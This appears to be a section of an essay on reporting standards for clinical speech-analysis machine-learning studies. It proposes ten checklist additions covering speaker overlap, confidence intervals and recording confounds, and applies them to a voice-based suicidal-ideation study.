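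### How a speech paper can comply and still mislead

Suppose the imagined team with 100 speakers and 2,500 segments writes, "We randomly assigned 80% of the recordings to training and 20% to testing." This satisfies item 12a of TRIPOD+AI, even though almost every speaker is in both sets. The TRIPOD+AI glossary rules out any overlap in participants, but no item in the checklist that researchers fill in requires them to confirm that they avoided it.

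Item 21 would expose the problem if the team counted people. The team would have to report about 100 participants in training and about 100 in testing, and a reader who knew that the corpus had only 100 would see that they were the same people. If the team counted recordings, it would report 2,000 and 500, and nothing would look wrong. Item 6b of REFORMS is better because its example is several samples from one patient.

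The standards leave a similar gap on confidence intervals. Both TRIPOD+AI (item 23a) and REFORMS (item 7b) require a measure of uncertainty, but a team can satisfy either with an interval that treats 500 segments from 20 people as 500 independent results. Collins and colleagues refer researchers with clustered data to a separate checklist. Their examples of clusters are hospitals and countries, so a speech researcher may not realise that one person's segments also form a cluster.

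Recording confounds are harder still to spot from a completed checklist. A team following item 20b of TRIPOD+AI describes its participants overall and for each data source, but not necessarily for patients and controls separately. Question 2.1 of PROBAST+AI is whether the team measured everyone in a similar way. If a team recorded patients in a ward and controls in an office, a reviewer could answer "no", but only if the paper mentions those locations.

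Item 6c of REFORMS requires researchers to explain why each input to the model is legitimate. This works well for hospital records, where a column might record a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. In speech research the input is often a whole recording, and a team can honestly call it legitimate without having noticed a background hum that is in the patients' recordings but not the controls'.

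Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they drew up their checklist, though they think many of its principles apply to these models. The checklist therefore has no item on whether a pretrained model's training data might include the test transcripts. A team that classifies transcripts with such a model should state when the model's training ended and whether the transcripts were public by then.

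Ng and colleagues' tutorial is specifically about speech, but it explains how to develop a model and is not a checklist for reporting one.

### Ten additions for speech studies

These ten items would close most of the gaps:

| Item to report | Error it exposes | Nearest general item |
|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers and recordings per class in each set | A test on a few people that looks like a test on hundreds | TRIPOD+AI 21 |
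| A statement that no speaker is in more than one set, and how the team checked | Identity confounding | REFORMS 6b |
| Whether the score counts segments, recordings or speakers | A score that depends mostly on the people with the most segments | None |
| Confidence intervals calculated over speakers | False precision from treating one person's segments as independent | TRIPOD+AI 23a |
| Which speakers the team used for scaling, feature selection, augmentation and tuning | Leakage from the test speakers | REFORMS 6a |
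| Number of models, settings and random seeds tried, and the spread of their results | Reporting the luckiest of many attempts | REFORMS 5a |
| Age, sex, room, microphone, dates and interviewer, for patients and controls separately | Recording confounds and demographic differences | PROBAST+AI 2.1 |
| Score from the silences alone | Background noise that reveals the diagnosis | None |
| Score from metadata alone | Age, site or symptoms that predict the diagnosis as well as speech does | REFORMS 5f |
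| Score on another team's recordings at the original threshold, or the word "none" | Patterns that hold in only one corpus | REFORMS 8a |

Most of these items take a sentence or less to report. The imagined team could write: "The test set had 10 patients and 10 controls, with 25 segments each, and none of these speakers were in the training or validation sets. We chose among 12 models on the validation speakers. By majority vote over each speaker's segments, the chosen model classified 16 of the 20 test speakers correctly (80%, 95% interval 58% to 92%). It classified 11 correctly from silence alone, and a model given only age, sex and microphone classified 12 correctly. We have no external results." A reader would then know that the margin of error is wide and that speech may have added little to age, sex and microphone.

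The silence-only and metadata-only scores require only a few extra rounds of training. Recording conditions are easy to report only if somebody wrote them down at the time, so researchers who use an old corpus such as Pitt may have to write "unknown". That is still useful, because readers then know that nobody has ruled out a confound.

Reporting standards add to researchers' paperwork, and a separate one for speech could easily go unread among the many that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues note that the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, lists more than 500. The ten items would probably do more good as a one-page supplement to TRIPOD+AI that speech journals and conferences required for every diagnostic paper.

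### The items applied to a study of suicidal thoughts

In *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect suicidal thoughts in Chinese university students from their voices. Students filled in a questionnaire and read 16 set sentences into their own phones. Counsellors assessed those whose answers suggested suicidal thoughts and confirmed 48 cases. The team chose 48 controls at random from students whose answers did not suggest suicidal thoughts. The best of seven models, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.813 and an accuracy of 74.8%.

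The paper does well on the items about speakers and leakage. All 16 recordings from each student stayed in the same one of the five cross-validation folds. The team averaged each student's features over the 16 sentences, so the results are out of 96 students rather than 1,536 recordings. In each round, the program chose 16 of the 570 features using only the training students.

Lyu and colleagues also report AUCs for all seven models. These range from 0.629 to 0.813, with a median of 0.772, so readers can take into account that the best result may be partly due to chance. The paper does not report results for multiple random seeds or multiple splits of the students, although a random forest depends on random choices.

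The confidence intervals are less convincing. The published 95% interval for the random forest's AUC is 0.77 to 0.84. Another model had almost the same AUC, 0.806, on the same students, but its interval, 0.72 to 0.88, is more than twice as wide. A standard approximation for 48 cases and 48 controls gives about 0.73 to 0.90 for the random forest, so the narrow interval is probably wrong. The methods section does not explain how the team calculated it, although item 7b of REFORMS requires this.

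The students with suicidal thoughts were older than the controls, with an average age of 19.3 compared with 18.3 (p = 0.001). Lyu and colleagues report this difference and warn that it may be a confound. If ages in each group followed a bell curve with the published average and standard deviation, ranking the students by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.69. A program can hardly tell an 18-year-old from a 19-year-old by voice, so age itself probably explains little of the 0.813. But older students may also differ in their year of study, where they live or which phone they own, and some of those differences could affect a recording.

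The methods section mentions an adjustment for age and sex, but the classifiers used speech features and the main results include no age-adjusted AUC. A score based on age alone would have given readers a baseline for the 0.813. Better still, the team could have matched controls to cases by age, which should have been possible with 715 eligible students.

The main text does not compare the two groups' phones or rooms either. The team ran noise reduction on every recording, which should have weakened background cues but would not remove the effect of a different microphone. The team reports no score for a model given only silence or only metadata, and acknowledges that it did no external test.

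The description of the participants reveals two more limits. Lyu and colleagues recommend voice analysis partly because students may hide suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, but they excluded students whose answers suggested concealment. The results therefore don't show whether the program works for the students who need it most. The researchers also excluded students whose questionnaires suggested suicidal thoughts but whom the counsellors did not confirm as cases. These borderline students would probably have been the hardest to classify.

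The random forest correctly identified 35 of the 48 cases and 38 of the 48 controls. About 7% of the 715 eligible students were confirmed cases, and if the model were used to screen a population with that prevalence, only about one in five positive results would be correct. Lyu and colleagues warn that accuracy measured in equal groups of cases and controls does not carry over to screening, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

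These weaknesses don't make it a bad study. It shows no sign of speaker overlap, and its accuracy is modest, whereas earlier studies of suicide risk that it cites reported an accuracy of 96% and an AUC of up to 1.00. Readers can find its weaknesses because the paper describes its methods in detail, and a vaguer paper with the same flaws would have looked stronger.

### How well researchers comply

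A standard has little effect if researchers ignore it. Under the 2015 version of STARD, a paper should include a table comparing test results with true diagnoses. But *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of programs that classify children's breathing sounds, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct that table. Many also did not specify a separate test set.

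*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, did not include a full PROBAST+AI assessment. So many papers failed to report their tuning and their safeguards against leakage that the ratings would mostly have measured missing information. Many of these papers were older than the tool, so their omissions show the problem that the new standards face but not whether the standards work.

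Reviewers have also begun to apply PROBAST+AI to speech research, for example in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely papers follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist, which would let reviewers compare speech research with other fields.

The best evidence that checklists can change behaviour comes from computer science. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Sharing code was becoming more common anyway, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase.

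*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of such standards, lists STARD-AI's length and lack of detailed instructions for authors as possible barriers to its use. Researchers are more likely to fill in a checklist if editors return papers submitted without one.

### What disclosure cannot do

Collins and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A team can report every item accurately even if it tested its program on six people in a noisy ward.

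Disclosure also depends on researchers describing their own work correctly. Essam and colleagues wrote that no patient was in both the training and test sets, but their results look like those of a recording-level split. Sha and colleagues found one case of speaker overlap only by reading the code. A checklist could not have made researchers report the noise in the Pitt recordings before they knew about it.

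Kapoor and colleagues point out that if the sample does not represent the population, collecting more data can narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

Readers also can't see the analyses that a team tried and left out. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 46 research teams worked on the same question with the same dataset and produced widely different models and performance estimates. A single team that tried even a few of those approaches could report only the most flattering result and still describe that analysis perfectly.

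### Fixing the plan and sharing the code

Preregistration makes this kind of choice visible. Before seeing the results, a team publishes its plan for the split, the features, the models and the main score, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Items 18c and 18d of TRIPOD+AI require a team to say where its plan and registration are, but a team can comply by saying it has neither. The COVID-19 audio study set its plan in advance, which is one reason to trust its disappointing result.

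Good ideas often come from looking at the data, and preregistration allows for this. A team can explore its training speakers as much as it likes, register the final method, and then test it once. Preregistration is less useful on a public corpus such as ADReSS, because the team has probably already read which methods score well on the test set.

Registration would also help with publication bias. None of the audits of speech research could count abandoned studies, but a public register would list them. Journals could go further and accept a paper based on its study plan, before anyone knows the accuracy, so that a well-run study that found 60% would be as publishable as one that found 95%.

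Shared code lets outsiders check the train-test split if the team releases it with the paper. Promises to share later are rarely kept. In one audit that Kapoor and colleagues cite, the auditors could not get the data for 93% of 1,792 biomedical papers that stated their data were available on request.

Checking code takes a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose two editors tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers that all used the same dataset. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had reproduced seven. Few journals could do this for every paper, so a more realistic rule is to require the code and leave the checking to readers who doubt a result.

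### Privacy and locked test sets

Outsiders usually need both the recordings and the code to reproduce a reported accuracy, but teams often can't publish patients' voices. Sharing features instead of audio only partly solves this problem. Lyu and colleagues analysed what they call deidentified features, but in the depression experiment by Yeh and colleagues, a simple classifier identified the speaker correctly from wav2vec embeddings 96% of the time. Someone with another recording of a participant might therefore be able to find that person in a file of embeddings.

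Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic version of the data when the real data are confidential. Outsiders can then run the code and see how it divides the speakers, but they can't use the synthetic data to check whether the reported accuracy is right.

An easier option is to publish a table with one row per speaker, giving an arbitrary code, the true diagnosis, the cross-validation fold and the program's score. The table contains no voice recordings, and readers could use it to recalculate the accuracy, the AUC and the confidence intervals.

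A locked test set held by a third party would protect speakers' privacy and make the test results more reliable. An independent body, such as a university or a public agency, would record patients and controls under one protocol and keep the recordings and diagnoses private. Teams would submit finished programs, which the body would run, returning only the scores. Teams could not train on the test speakers, use them to choose features or examine their programs' errors on the test recordings.

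Such a test set would be expensive. Measuring a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% to within 5 points takes about 196 patients and 196 controls, three and a half times as many people as NeuroVoz has. The holder would also have to limit how often each team could submit, because teams could gradually work out the answers from their scores, and recruit new speakers every few years. Companies may refuse to hand over their programs. If they processed the recordings on their own computers instead, the voices would no longer be confidential.

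Keeping the test set secret would not protect against a recording confound, and outsiders could not check for one. The holder should therefore publish the scores that models achieve on the test set when given only the silent parts of the recordings, and when given only the metadata.

### Validating the measurements first

Berisha and colleagues think that the usual approach, in which a program goes straight from a recording to a diagnosis, asks too much of a small corpus. They recommend a framework from research on wearable sensors that has three stages. Measuring how fast a person speaks would go through them like this:

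| Stage | Question | Example for speaking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the equipment capture the signal faithfully where people will use it? | Play the same speech to several phones in ordinary rooms and compare the recordings |
| Analytical validation | Does the program measure the behaviour correctly? | Compare its syllables per second with a count by trained listeners |
| Clinical validation | Does the measure follow the illness? | Compare it with clinicians' ratings in new patients |

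According to Berisha and colleagues, speech researchers tend to skip to clinical validation. A team that begins with verification may notice that its ward laptop and office headset record differently before the difference can affect an accuracy. Analytical validation needs no diagnoses, so the team can use healthy volunteers, who are much easier to find than patients. Other teams can then reuse the validated measure for any disease that affects speaking rate.

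They also advise teams with only tens of speakers not to train a program on diagnoses. Such a team could instead develop a measure of one behaviour that changes with the disease, such as talking around a word that won't come to mind, and check it against the transcripts. A team could still use a large neural network, for example by training it on healthy speech to measure how nasal a voice is and then applying it to patients.

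A diagnostic model with five validated measures is less prone to overfitting than one with 6,373 features, and a clinician can see why it produced a particular diagnosis. Ng and colleagues adopt the same three stages and propose continuing the checks after a clinic starts using the model, because equipment and patients change.

Even a perfectly measured speaking rate may be a poor guide to diagnosis, because slow speech occurs in depression, Parkinson's disease and ordinary tiredness. A short list of familiar measures could also miss a real sign of disease that an embedding would capture. Several of the researchers who proposed the approach work for Aural Analytics, a speech-analysis company, so they have a commercial interest in validated speech measures.

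Even with validated measures, a study still needs a sound test of the final diagnosis. A program can measure speaking rate correctly and still be tested on the speakers it was trained on, or on patients who are 20 years older than the controls. But if a small clinical study uses only a few measures, already validated on other people, its model has much less to learn from the patients, and the researchers can keep more of them for testing.
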